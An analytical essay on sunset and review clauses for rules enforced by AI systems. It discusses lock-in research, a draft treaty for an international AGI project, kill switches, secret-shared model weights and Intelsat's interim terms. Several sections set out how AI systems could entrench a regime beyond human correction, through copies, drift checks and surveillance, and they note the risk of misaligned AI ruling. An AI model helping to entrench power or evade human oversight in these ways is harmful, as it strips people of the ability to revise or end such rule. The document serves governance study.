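# Sunset clauses and mandatory revision for rules enforced by AI systems

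## How a rule held by an AI system could outlast its makers

A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a stated date, or after a stated event, unless somebody renews it. Legislators have long used such clauses to keep emergency powers, taxes and public bodies from outliving their purpose. Some writers on AI now propose the same device for a new kind of rule, the AI-enforced mandate, which AI systems interpret and enforce without needing willing human enforcers.

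Suppose the ruler of a small country bars anyone from leaving without a permit and writes detailed instructions on who gets one. AI systems read the applications, decide the hard cases and direct the machines that stop anyone who tries to cross without a permit. The guards and clerks who once did this work retired years before the ruler's death, so nobody remains who could choose to let someone through. Thirty years after he dies, the AI systems still enforce the rule, though hardly any citizens want it.

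No AI system is publicly known to hold such a mandate today, though one could in the future. Many laws, treaties and rulers' powers have time limits, and they offer the closest evidence on whether a mandate's time limit can survive the people or institution that governs through the mandate.

### How old rules fade

Rulers have tried to bind their successors without machines. In a televised speech on 30 December 1969, Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, announced that he had left everything tied up, and well tied up, now that his parliament, the Cortes, had approved Prince Juan Carlos as his successor. *Atado y mal atado* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 2014) traces the image of the knot to a 1962 speech in which Franco named the guarantors as the will of most Spaniards and the faithful guard of the army. A 1958 law had declared the regime's founding principles "permanent and immutable". Franco died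 on 20 November 1975. The Cortes, many of whose members he had appointed himself, passed a law 363 days later that led to free elections and to its own abolition (Sánchez Navarro, 1990, *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes*). Franco's arrangements depended on people who could undo them, and they did so through the regime's own legal procedure.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls death "a natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI. But when dictators die in office, their regimes usually survive for at least the following year. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and the regime remained intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases, according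 to the news report *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). They wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, that coups occurred in 6 percent of cases in the year of such a death, compared with 32 percent when autocrats left power in other ways. Spain after Franco was an exception. A regime can survive its founder and drop his policies, so these figures don't measure how long a dictator's rules last.

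In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. As a counterpoint, they cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Rules and regimes can end in several ways besides the death of their makers. A regime needs soldiers, judges and clerks, and coups succeed when the security forces launch them or stand aside. Many rules end when officials stop applying them, and some legal systems have a doctrine called desuetude, under which long disuse makes a law invalid. New technology can change the values behind a rule, as farming favoured hierarchy over the equality of smaller groups and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Populations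 can revolt, and foreign armies can invade, as they did twelve years into Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich". The example of other countries can also weaken a regime. Caplan argues that party members in the Soviet Union lost faith partly because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier.

The social theorist Jon Elster, quoted at the start of Sánchez-Cuenca's book, wrote that an individual can bind himself through a legal framework outside himself, but that "nothing is external to society", so societies can always remove their own constraints if they want to. An AI system that enforced a mandate without human help might be the exception, because a society, or one person in it, could entrust its will to something outside society.

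### Storing the rule, judging by it, enforcing it

Finnveden and colleagues explain step by step how a rule held by an AI system could outlast its makers. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human.

The ruler must first record what he wants, and writing is a poor way to do it. The Bible's writers, for example, set down too little of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created. An AI system could record much more by questioning the ruler at length about edge cases, such as a sick child who needs treatment in a foreign hospital or a husband who works abroad. It could then decide new cases as he would have done. If engineers learn to emulate whole human brains, the ruler could leave a copy of his own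 mind.

The rule must also be protected against damage. The simplest kind of error correction is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy of a binary digit has an independent one in a hundred chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The risk falls exponentially as copies are added, and more efficient codes do better still. Computation can be protected in a similar way if the system runs each part several times on different hardware and passes on the most common result. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. All of this assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer could destroy every copy in it, so the copies have to be kept in many places. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could erase the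 rule.

Error correction keeps data intact, but it doesn't protect a system against changes caused by learning. Thirty years on, the border system faces new illnesses, new kinds of travel document and new neighbours, and it has to learn about them to do its job. If an AI system's goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main remedy is for the institution to start a fresh copy of the original system when a hard case comes up, because that copy has had no chance to drift, and to tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two of the framers of the US Constitution, and asking them what they meant.

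Even a fresh judge has to learn some facts, and the order in which it hears them may sway it. So the institution starts many copies, gives each a different summary of the case, lets them argue and takes a majority vote. Voting removes random drift, but it doesn't help when an argument pushes every copy the same way. To catch such arguments, less-informed copies supervise the better-informed ones and raise the alarm when an honest summary of the new reasoning looks to them like a breach of the rule. If the trouble persists, the institution can keep the argument away from its systems. At the extreme, it can halt philosophy, or all technological progress, so that no unforeseen case arises. A rule that would not survive scrutiny might therefore last, because nobody with any power would be in a position to scrutinise it.

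In the last step, the institution stops needing human supporters. If AI systems can do every task it needs to survive, from supplying energy to commanding the army, people can no longer harm it by withholding their work. They would have to attack it, and AI systems could watch them closely enough to prevent that. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the price of one human-level AI watcher for each person. In 2022, they put the price of computing power that probably matches or exceeds a human brain's at about ten dollars an hour, and they expected it to fall. They doubt that a regime would need so much surveillance. It would have to keep others from acquiring the weapons to challenge it and from leaving to build a rival elsewhere, and in some circumstances it might also have to stop certain ideas from spreading.

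Together, the steps remove most of the listed ways that rules fade. The judge does not die, the enforcers do not tire or defect, and no rule falls into disuse unless its instructions allow it. Foreign pressure remains unless the regime has no serious rivals.

### What the argument assumes, and how sure its proponents are

One main assumption behind this scenario is that somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody has yet. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime would need to solve only an easier version, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant regime could use slow, expensive methods. If people build powerful AI without solving the problem, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

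The other assumption is that the institution has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep it. The paper describes how stable such an institution could be, but hardly discusses how likely anyone is to found one. It presents its arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid. It is less certain about alignment and drift, where it gives no credible objection to total stability but also offers no argument that rules out every source of drift. It is most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, since such a society could simply stagnate. For a society that lasts trillions of years, it argues for at least a 20 percent probability that stability is feasible, and names alien civilisations as most likely to disrupt it.

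These numbers are judgements without experimental support. The far end of the range hardly matters for sunset clauses, because a border kept closed for two centuries against everyone's wishes would be bad enough, and that would require much less than perfect stability.

In MacAskill's version, the government need not already be dominant. It aligns an AGI to a constitution, gives it the power to enforce that constitution, stores copies of the AGI in several places, and reloads the original to check its successors. A single country could do this within its own borders, but the arrangement would last indefinitely only if the country became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could do it by treaty, provided each could verify that the other's police and military AI systems were loyal to the text. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen.

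He imagines leaders of a world government who can count on only ten years in power, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a ten-year mandate could do the same, and would first want to remove the mandate's end date.

### Stability with an exit built in

Lock-in is the point after which an important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it by uncertainty. Before lock-in, the feature's long-run outcome is notably uncertain, and afterwards a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. They chose this over Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice*, that a locked-in feature is almost impossible to change, because "impossible" raises the question of who might change it. The people in charge of a locked-in society may be able to change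 it but never do so.

Under the uncertainty definition, lock-in need not freeze everything. An institution can be stable against some causes of change and open to others. For example, its values could depend only on certain people's decisions. The authors think it plausibly good to have an institution that is stable against everything except "a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection". They note that the mechanisms that prevent a revolution could still let the population change the system by voting.

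Every proposal for limiting AI-enforced mandates has the designers choose an exit, such as an expiry date, a vote or a process of reflection, and protect it with the same storage, copies and supervision that protect the rule. In principle, these safeguards could preserve a border law's expiry date for a thousand years as easily as the law itself. In practice, the date is less safe, because the regime that made the law has a strong reason to tamper with the date and none to tamper with the law.

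### Three devices, and what happens when nobody acts

The proposals use three devices, which differ most in their default outcome: what holds after the deadline if nobody decides anything.

Suppose first that the ruler's instructions carried a sunset clause of twenty years. On the last day the systems stop enforcing the permit rule and the border opens, unless the country has decided to keep it closed. That positive decision is reauthorization, and those who want the closure have to win it. (Whether engineers can build an AI system that reliably keeps to an end date is a separate technical question.)

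A review clause requires somebody to reconsider a rule at a set time, but the rule stays in force if nobody acts. If the border closure had a review clause instead of a sunset clause, an assembly would have to examine it after twenty years and publish its findings. The border would stay closed if the assembly never met or could not agree. *Tuesday 22nd March 2011* (Parallel Parliament, 2011) records a British ministerial statement that required ministers to publish a review of each new regulation within five years. A regulation might need renewal to stay in force only if it also had a sunset clause.

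The third device has no deadline. The systems enforce the ruler's instructions until a majority of those entitled to vote at the time votes otherwise, and then they obey the vote. The border can open at any time, but it stays closed until such a vote, so here too the dead ruler's instructions stay in force if no one acts. Much depends on who may vote and who counts the votes.

The disagreement between the first device and the third goes back at least to September 1789, when Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that a generation may bind only itself. Using the Comte de Buffon's mortality tables, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year and 348,417 members over the age of 21. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After 19 years, the majority that made a law no longer exists, and enforcing the law becomes "an act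 of force and not of right". Jefferson expected the objection that the living can always repeal laws they dislike. He answered that repeal is no equivalent, because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils and bribery corrupts them. He concluded that a law that lapses by itself is easier to manage than one that somebody has to repeal.

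In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison granted that obstacles to legislation make a power of repeal a weaker protection against oppression than a chance to reject the law afresh. But the same obstacles would block renewal, he argued, so laws that people want would lapse too. Most property rights would become "absolutely defunct", and a government that needed a fresh act to continue might leave an interregnum. If the ruler's AI systems also ran the courts and the land registry under the same mandate, a single expiry date would shut the courts as well as open the border. Giving the border rule its own date would meet part of this objection.

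Madison relied on tacit assent, the idea that if nobody positively dissents from a law, one may infer that the living accept it. That inference is reasonable when the living staff the courts and the army, because a law they detest will sooner or later go unenforced. It fails when an AI system enforces the law. A system that enforces a border closure will keep the border closed whether the citizens accept the rule or have merely found that nothing they do makes a difference, so an observer cannot infer acceptance from their silence.

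## The proposal to make AI-enforced institutions seek renewal

A mandate's designers could make it expire unless people decide to renew it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill argues that any major new law or institution should have a clause requiring people to reauthorize it after a set period, such as 20 years. He also suggests measuring the period in computation, so that a law would end after computers had done a certain amount of work.

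This proposal is one of a long list of ideas, many of which MacAskill expects to prove misguided or even harmful. He doesn't discuss who would vote on renewal, how large a majority they would need, or what would stop a regime from deleting the clause. Temporary rules appeal to him most where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, including on the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space and perhaps the governance of any project to build AGI. Nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, so a law that granted or refused rights to AI systems in 2030 would rest on a guess, and faithful enforcement could keep that law in force for centuries.

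MacAskill cites Jefferson's 19-year rule in support, though he adds in a footnote to *How to Make the Future Better* that the rule would not apply to a generation that never died. He suspects that, over long enough periods, morality should treat a person's later self as a different person. He also concedes that rival groups might spend huge sums on influence as a renewal date approached. That spending would rise with the institution's power, so a vote on the charter of a project that ran most of the world's AI would attract far more lobbying than a vote on a border rule.

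### A clock that counts computation

A fixed renewal date may come too late if AI speeds everything up. MacAskill expects that an economy doubling every six months would destabilise governments. It would be about a thousand times larger after five years, when a 20-year border rule written at the start would still have 15 years to run. If AI systems did most of a society's thinking by then, the amount of computation might be a better guide than the date to how much had changed. MacAskill calls time measured this way "subjective".

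He names no amount. Suppose the drafters set a budget of 20 times the computation that the society uses per year when the law takes effect. With no growth, the budget lasts 20 years. If annual use grows smoothly by a factor g each year, the total used after t years, measured in years of use at the starting rate, is (g^t − 1)/ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The law expires when that total reaches 20, after t = ln(1 + 20 ln g)/ln g years. If use doubles each year (g = 2), the budget lasts about 3.9 years. The growth rates below are illustrations, not forecasts.

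| Growth in annual computation | Life of the first budget | Life of a second budget of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 percent a year | 11.2 years | 5.3 years |
| Twofold each year | 3.9 years | 11 months |
| Fourfold each year | 2.4 years | 6 months |
| Fivefold each year | 2.2 years | 5 months |

The second budget runs out much sooner because annual use has grown so much by then, about fifteenfold if it doubles every year. The drafters could avoid this by recalculating the budget at each renewal from the current rate of use. Every term would then last 3.9 years if use doubles each year, and 2.2 years if it grows fivefold each year.

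Those terms are still short for human beings, whose deliberation does not speed up as data centres grow. The members of Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications satellite network, took four years to negotiate their permanent agreements and bring them into force. Under yearly doubling, negotiators working at that pace would miss the deadline even if they started on the day the law took effect. In a country with elections every four or five years, a term of 2.2 years could begin and end between elections. If renewals fell every five months, the assembly would probably either renew by routine or ask AI systems to do the work, perhaps the same systems whose mandate was up for renewal.

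A 20-year term measured by the calendar gives people time to think, but if computation doubled every year, the society's computers would do about a million times the first year's work before anyone voted. By then, the regime could have used that computation to make sure the vote couldn't remove it.

A computation budget would at least give a regime a reason to slow down, since it could extend its term by computing less. But the regime could cheat more easily than with a calendar date, because computation is measured by meters in data centres that it may own. The budget could also miss the effects of better software. In the most extreme scenario in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A meter that counted operations would not register this gain, so society could be transformed before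 the regime had used much of its budget.

An event can also start the process. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for a convention that would begin when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The US would then pause frontier development for one month and invite other nations to draft treaties. This trigger doesn't require an estimate of growth, but drafters would have less time than in any row of the table.

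### A draft treaty with a deadline

The same series contains the most detailed proposal for a temporary AI institution, a plain-English draft treaty for an international project to build AGI. The author modeled it on Intelsat, calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. In a footnote to the version that Forethought posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, the author expresses growing doubts about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to them more likely to solve the alignment problem.

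Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that an AGI project should start under temporary rules. Whoever builds AGI first has to choose the rules it follows, and the obvious choice is to let the project's governing board settle unclear cases and change the rules. If AI systems improved AI very quickly, the project might gain a large enough lead to dominate every government. Its charter would then be the constitution of a world government, even if its founders had meant only to regulate a laboratory. People would design a better world government after more thought and with help from AGI, so the first charter should require its members to renegotiate it after some years. The argument applies only to the extent that such a fast and concentrated takeoff is likely, and Forethought does not claim to know how likely it is.

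The draft treaty therefore describes itself as an interim arrangement. Members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The draft defines AGI much as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do, and an expert committee would settle any dispute over whether it had arrived. The fixed year prevents the committee from postponing the deadline indefinitely by refusing to recognise AGI. It also means that if AGI were developed in 2044, members would have about a year to make definitive arrangements.

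Read literally, the draft requires members to agree on something by the deadline, but if they fail to, it neither ends the project nor extends the interim terms. Because the project would not end automatically, the provision is closer to a review clause than to the reauthorization clause that MacAskill proposed five months earlier.

The other members would be in a weak bargaining position whether the interim terms continued or lapsed after the deadline. Votes follow investment, and the US would hold 52 percent of the equity. The other eight founding members (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 percent. The draft reserves 10 percent for all countries in good standing, and non-founding members could buy the remaining 23 percent. If the terms continued, the US would keep its majority on ordinary decisions and would have little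 reason to bargain. If they lapsed, the members' promise not to train very large models on their own would lapse too, and half of the project's computing power would be in the US.

The default could be fixed in advance, but the same votes decide amendments. The treaty text requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including changes to the treaty. The US and the other founders together hold 67 percent, just enough. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, and the draft does not specify whether their shares count in the total. If they do not, the US share of the vote rises as non-voting equity grows, and reaches two-thirds when non-voting equity is 22 percent of all equity. The US could then remove the deadline alone. The proposal that accompanies the draft also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, to agree to major decisions, but the treaty text does not.

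### Who could switch the project off

The votes protect the deadline only weakly, so much depends on who could physically stop the systems. The proposal offers two safeguards in case the US seizes the project's data centres after AGI exists, though neither appears in the draft treaty. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Engineers would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and distribute parts to the founders so that decrypting them would take six of the nine.

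The note suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, or something like it, for the weights. The secret could be the key that decrypts them, which can be treated as a number. In the simplest version, any two holders can recover the secret. Someone draws a straight line that crosses a graph's vertical axis at the height of the secret number and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone leaves every value possible. To require six holders, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

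If the founders do nothing, a model with locked weights does not run, while a model with a kill switch keeps running. Locked weights therefore work like a sunset clause, and a kill switch works like a power of repeal, which somebody has to use.

However, a model needs decrypted weights to run, so once six founders have combined their shares, whoever operates the data centre may be able to keep a copy and continue using the model without the founders' consent. To make the lock enforce a renewal date, engineers would have to re-encrypt the weights at the end of each term and destroy every working copy, and inspectors would have to confirm that none remained. The proposal does not link the shares or the switches to the treaty's deadline.

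The author thinks the US might plausibly refuse to give other leaders kill switches for data centres on its soil, and offers a milder variant that Lukas Finnveden suggested. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own chips if others broke the agreement. If the US government seized the project, the other founders could hurt it by destroying their chips, but it would still have its own.

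A keyholder is a party outside the regime whose consent is needed for renewal, and the founders only partly fit that description. Japan or the Netherlands would be an outside check against an American takeover. But the founders also sit on the project's board and profit from it in proportion to their investment. If the whole project came to rule countries that had never joined, the founders would be the regime, and renewal would require only their own consent.

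### A library's AI with a three-year charter

Expiry is easier to arrange when the system is small. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes a design by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They call it a Kami, after the Japanese idea of a small spirit that belongs to one place. A Kami serves a defined community, has deliberate caps on its computing power and reach, and expires unless the community decides to continue it.

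In Stanger's example, a county historical society keeps a Kami that answers questions about old deeds, newspapers and oral histories. Its charter runs for three years. Unless the society's board votes to renew it, the system retires and the archive stays. Because the records do not depend on the AI system that reads them, this arrangement answers part of Madison's worry that a general expiry would wipe out property along with the laws. The cap on computing power also removes the problem of the two clocks, because if annual use cannot grow, three years on the calendar and three years' worth of computation run out on the same day.

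The design is still mostly an idea. Stanger writes that none of it is hypothetical, but her examples from Taiwan and from Bowling Green, Kentucky, concern online public consultation, and she reports no Kami that has reached the end of its charter. Success in a library would also be weak evidence that the design would work for an AI system that commands border machines or an army. A historical society's board can retire its Kami because the Kami has no means of resisting and nobody's power depends on it.

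### Deals that work only if nobody can reopen them

MacAskill's proposal treats the power to reopen a decision as valuable, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) identifies a class of agreements that this power would ruin. The paper starts with the example of insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but no insurer will sell the policy after lightning has struck.

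In one of the paper's examples, Annie and Bob face two equally likely futures. In the rich future each will have 100 units of resources, and in the poor one each will have 10. Annie cares only about her average, which is 55. Bob cares about proportions, so a fall from 100 to 10 hurts him as much as a fall from 1,000 to 100. For him the gamble is worth a guaranteed 31.6 units, the square root of 100 × 10. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the future is rich and that she will pay him 8 if it is poor. Both gain from this agreement. Bob now has 70 or 18 units, which he values as much as a guaranteed 35.5, and Annie has 130 or 2, an average of 66.

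Suppose this contract lapses unless both sides renew it once they know which future has arrived. Bob would decline in the rich future to save his 30 units, and Annie would decline in the poor future to save her 8. Each can predict what the other will do, so the contract is worthless from the day they sign it.

The paper's main application is to great powers. Suppose the US and China each believe they have an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser one. If both care equally about equal proportional gains, as Bob does, the gamble is worth only 100 guaranteed units to each. A treaty that gave each side 5,000 would be worth fifty times as much. Together they need only 200 units to be as well off as in the race, so the deal creates a surplus of 9,800.

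The surplus falls as the outcome becomes clearer. When one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, the surplus is about 6,000 units. At 99 percent it is under 900, and the stronger side would accept no less than about 91 percent of the total. Waiting reduces the surplus even if nobody can predict which side will pull ahead. If the odds are even today and will move next year to 90 to 10 in one direction or the other, each side's average chance remains one half, but the surplus will drop from 9,800 to about 6,000 either way. The paper shows that the surplus can be expected to shrink with time from any starting odds.

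A reauthorization clause would bring that loss back. If the treaty expired after 20 years and one side by then had a 99 percent chance of winning a race, the parties would renegotiate on terms that gave the weaker side at most 9 percent. Both governments would foresee this, so each might race for the strongest bargaining position as the date approached, and the treaty could collapse before it expired.

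The arithmetic depends heavily on how much the parties dislike risk. With a milder aversion, such as valuing resources by their square root, a government would value the gamble at about 2,550 units, and the surplus at even odds would fall by half. A government that cared only about its average outcome would gain nothing from the deal. The argument also rests on the assumptions that one side will win everything without a treaty and that both sides agree on the odds.

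Another assumption, more important for sunset clauses, is that the parties' strength diverges during the term. The paper considers enforcing a deal by having both powers grow in proportion, so that neither can ever break away. If they managed that, they would reach the renewal date with about the same relative strength as when they signed, and could renew on the same terms. An expiry date is therefore most harmful when a treaty fails to keep the balance of power, and fairly harmless otherwise.

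### AI systems as guarantors

A permanent treaty between great powers needs its own means of enforcement, because no higher authority will enforce it. The usual penalties of sanctions and lost reputation no longer deter a side that is confident it could take everything. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a promise, but neither can convince the other that it will keep its word.

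Proportional growth is one partial solution, and it has precedents in arms control. The Soviet Union and the US checked each other's nuclear arsenals by satellite and inspection under the SALT and START treaties, and limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The method works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single act of cheating is decisive, so it would fail for a technology that a government could build up in secret.

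AI systems might offer stronger guarantees. A government could put AI systems in charge of retaliation, and they would retaliate even after doing so had become pointless. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system did something similar for nuclear weapons, though far more crudely. A government could also set up AI systems to damage its own assets if it broke the treaty. Or the two powers could jointly build an impartial military force under AI control, strong enough to deter either from defecting. In the past, rivals would have had a strong reason to capture such a world police force, since whoever controlled it would rule. The paper suggests that the motives of a jointly designed AI system could be tamper-proof and easy for both sides to verify.

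That force would be an AI-enforced mandate in the fullest sense. It would hold later governments to the decision of earlier ones, against their will if necessary, and this is what makes the treaty credible. MacAskill wants to limit this property in a world constitution, but the insurer needs it in a contract.

The author is cautious about whether any of this would work. Each power would have to inspect the other's self-punishing systems, so the problem of verification would remain. Leaders might also find the arrangements too strange or untested to trust. On enforcement in general, the author is "more hopeful than not" but fairly unsure. The scheme for a joint force also depends on solving the alignment problem and on both powers being able to recognise the solution.

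### The reply from those who want expiry dates

The strongest reply, which the March 2026 paper discusses at length, is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. The law stops children from signing long employment contracts because they don't yet understand what they would be giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with inflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. People might recover from such a mistake by working, but not if AI had made human labour nearly worthless.

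An expiry date can also make agreement possible, because a government that fears being trapped may prefer no treaty to a permanent one. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and the paper grants that the prospect of review may have persuaded them to sign. MacAskill similarly argues that Intelsat's temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the US.

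The paper proposes several compromises. A first treaty could cover only resources that would be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate over the rest later. Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may sign away, for example at 10 percent. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, judged that they had misunderstood what they were signing. The model would have to judge the decision to sign by what people could have known at the time, since otherwise every party that lost out would ask to cancel.

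When finm summarised the paper for an online forum in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested going further. If the parties can trust some later judge to cancel a bad deal, they could agree now only on general principles of exchange and let wiser people work out the terms later. This would avoid many early mistakes, but whoever interpreted the principles would control the whole bargain, and a party that expected to be stronger later would want to choose the interpreter.

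The argument for permanent deals covers fewer mandates than it may seem to. It applies to agreements that divide something between risk-averse parties who all take part in the bargain and don't yet know which of them will come out ahead. A dead ruler's border rule meets none of these conditions and insures nobody. Some parts of a world government's constitution work as insurance, such as each country's share of power, but many don't, such as its laws on speech, punishment or the treatment of AI systems. The paper suggests that early deals should settle only who owns what, not how owners may use it. Drafters could likewise make the shares permanent and let the rules on use expire.

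Even when a treaty divides shares, the gain goes to the governments that sign it. The paper's general argument is that every party is better off by its own standards and nobody else is harmed, but a treaty that lasts a thousand years mostly binds people who were not parties to it. They may accept a division that prevented a war, but their countries may no longer resemble the two that agreed to it.

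MacAskill's argument covers mandates that rest on knowledge people expect to gain. It is strongest for the rights of AI systems, where a few decades of research might change everybody's mind. It is weakest for an agreement whose value comes from what the parties don't know, because new knowledge destroys that value.

### Protections that some would never put to a vote

MacAskill's wording covers every major new law, including a ban on torture or biological weapons. His reason for the clause fits those laws less well, since few people expect to learn that torture was right after all. The case for making them permanent is that they would otherwise lapse by default. Suppose AI systems in the border country also enforced a ban on torture, subject to renewal every 20 years. A deadlocked assembly could let the ban lapse even though nobody had voted for torture. Rights are also meant to protect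 unpopular people from the present majority, so that majority is a poor judge of whether to renew them.

Expiry dates would also create a problem for weapons bans, similar to the one with great-power treaties. As the date approached, each side would have reason to prepare the banned weapon in case the other did. *Law Following AI 3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of nations that forgo military AI in return for security assurances from those that develop it. If the assurances expired after 20 years, a nation that had kept its side of the bargain might have neither military AI nor protection.

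Human habits have sometimes sustained such bans independently of their text. Stanger cites the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who showed that the taboo on chemical weapons held because military organisations had absorbed it into their culture. An army run by AI systems might have no such culture, and if its instructions contained the ban only until a certain date, the ban could then disappear entirely.

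One could therefore let a regime's powers expire but make the limits on those powers permanent. MacAskill does not draw this distinction, and it would be hard to enforce because almost any power can be written as a protection. The ruler who closed the border could have described his permit rule as protecting citizens' right to be safe from foreign dangers. The drafters would have to decide whether such a rule was really a power or a protection while the ruler was still in charge of the drafting.

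## Intelsat and the United Nations: two promises of revision

The draft treaty for an AGI project takes its promise of "definitive arrangements" from Intelsat. In 1964 the United States persuaded its allies to accept an American majority in Intelsat by agreeing to renegotiate the terms a few years later. The founders of the United Nations had made a similar promise in 1945 to countries that disliked the veto held by the five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat in 1973, but the UN has never held its conference to review the Charter, and the five permanent members still have their veto.

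Neither promise was a sunset clause. If nobody had acted, the dominant countries in both organisations would have kept their position, so the default outcome can't explain why only one promise led to a revision.

### What the United States obtained in 1964

At the start of 1964 only the US had launched communications satellites, and American officials thought European countries were several years away from launching any on their own rockets. That February a US delegation went to Rome to discuss a worldwide satellite network with 22 European governments and Canada. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. Officials expected the Europeans to press for assurances that the US would not monopolise the system indefinitely. They thought the US might have to give these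 assurances to get agreement that Comsat would manage the network at first. Comsat was a private company that Congress had provided for in 1962 to build a satellite system with other nations.

Comsat later gave the public a different reason for the interim terms. According to its newsletter, COMSAT News (1969), satellite technology was developing so quickly in 1964 that nobody could have foreseen everything that would matter. The two reasons are compatible, and MacAskill gives versions of both for making rules about AI temporary.

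The interim agreement came into force on 20 August 1964. It gave each member a quota that set its share of both the costs and the votes (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966). Negotiators based the quotas mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. The US received 61.0 percent and the United Kingdom, the next largest, 8.4 percent. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) gives the American share as 60.1 percent, but the nineteen quotas in the agreement's annex add up to 100 only if it is 61.0.

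The difference matters because countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. A US quota of 60.1 percent could have fallen just below half. At 61.0 percent, it could fall no lower than 50.6 percent, so the negotiators had protected the American majority however many countries joined.

A committee of the larger members ran the system. The US held a majority of the votes, so it could block any proposal and could pass an ordinary one alone if enough other members attended. On fourteen listed matters, such as budgets and large contracts, a decision also needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the US needed the support of at least some Europeans to pass these decisions.

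If the committee failed to agree within sixty days on the type of satellite, a budget, a contract or a launch needed for the early stages of the network, the required margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that many. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision for two months but could not stop it if those three countries sided with the US. The lower margin worked as a default rule, and it favored the US, the strongest member, once the sixty days had passed.

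### What the agreement promised, and its default

In return for these terms, the weaker members got Article IX. It required the committee to report on definitive arrangements within a year after the first global system began operating, and no later than 1 January 1969. The report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The US government then had to call an international conference within three months, and the members had to try to bring the new arrangements into force by 1 January 1970.

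These duties set a strict procedure but left the outcome largely open. The definitive arrangements had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments, keep to the aims in the preamble and give every party an opportunity to contribute to general policy. The article did not require the US to give up its majority. The committee even had to consider whether to continue the interim arrangements permanently, so the members could have fully kept the promise while changing almost nothing.

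Under Article XV, the interim agreement would remain in effect until definitive arrangements entered into force. It had no end date, and the target of 1 January 1970 had no legal effect on it. If the conference had failed to agree on a text, the US would have kept its majority and Comsat would have continued to manage the satellites. A dissatisfied member could leave on three months' notice, after settling its debts, but in the 1960s it had no comparable network to join.

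Article IX was a review clause in the terms used for AI-enforced mandates. It was a strong one because it set a date, required a specific body to report and required a specific government to call the meeting. The default outcome still favoured the US.

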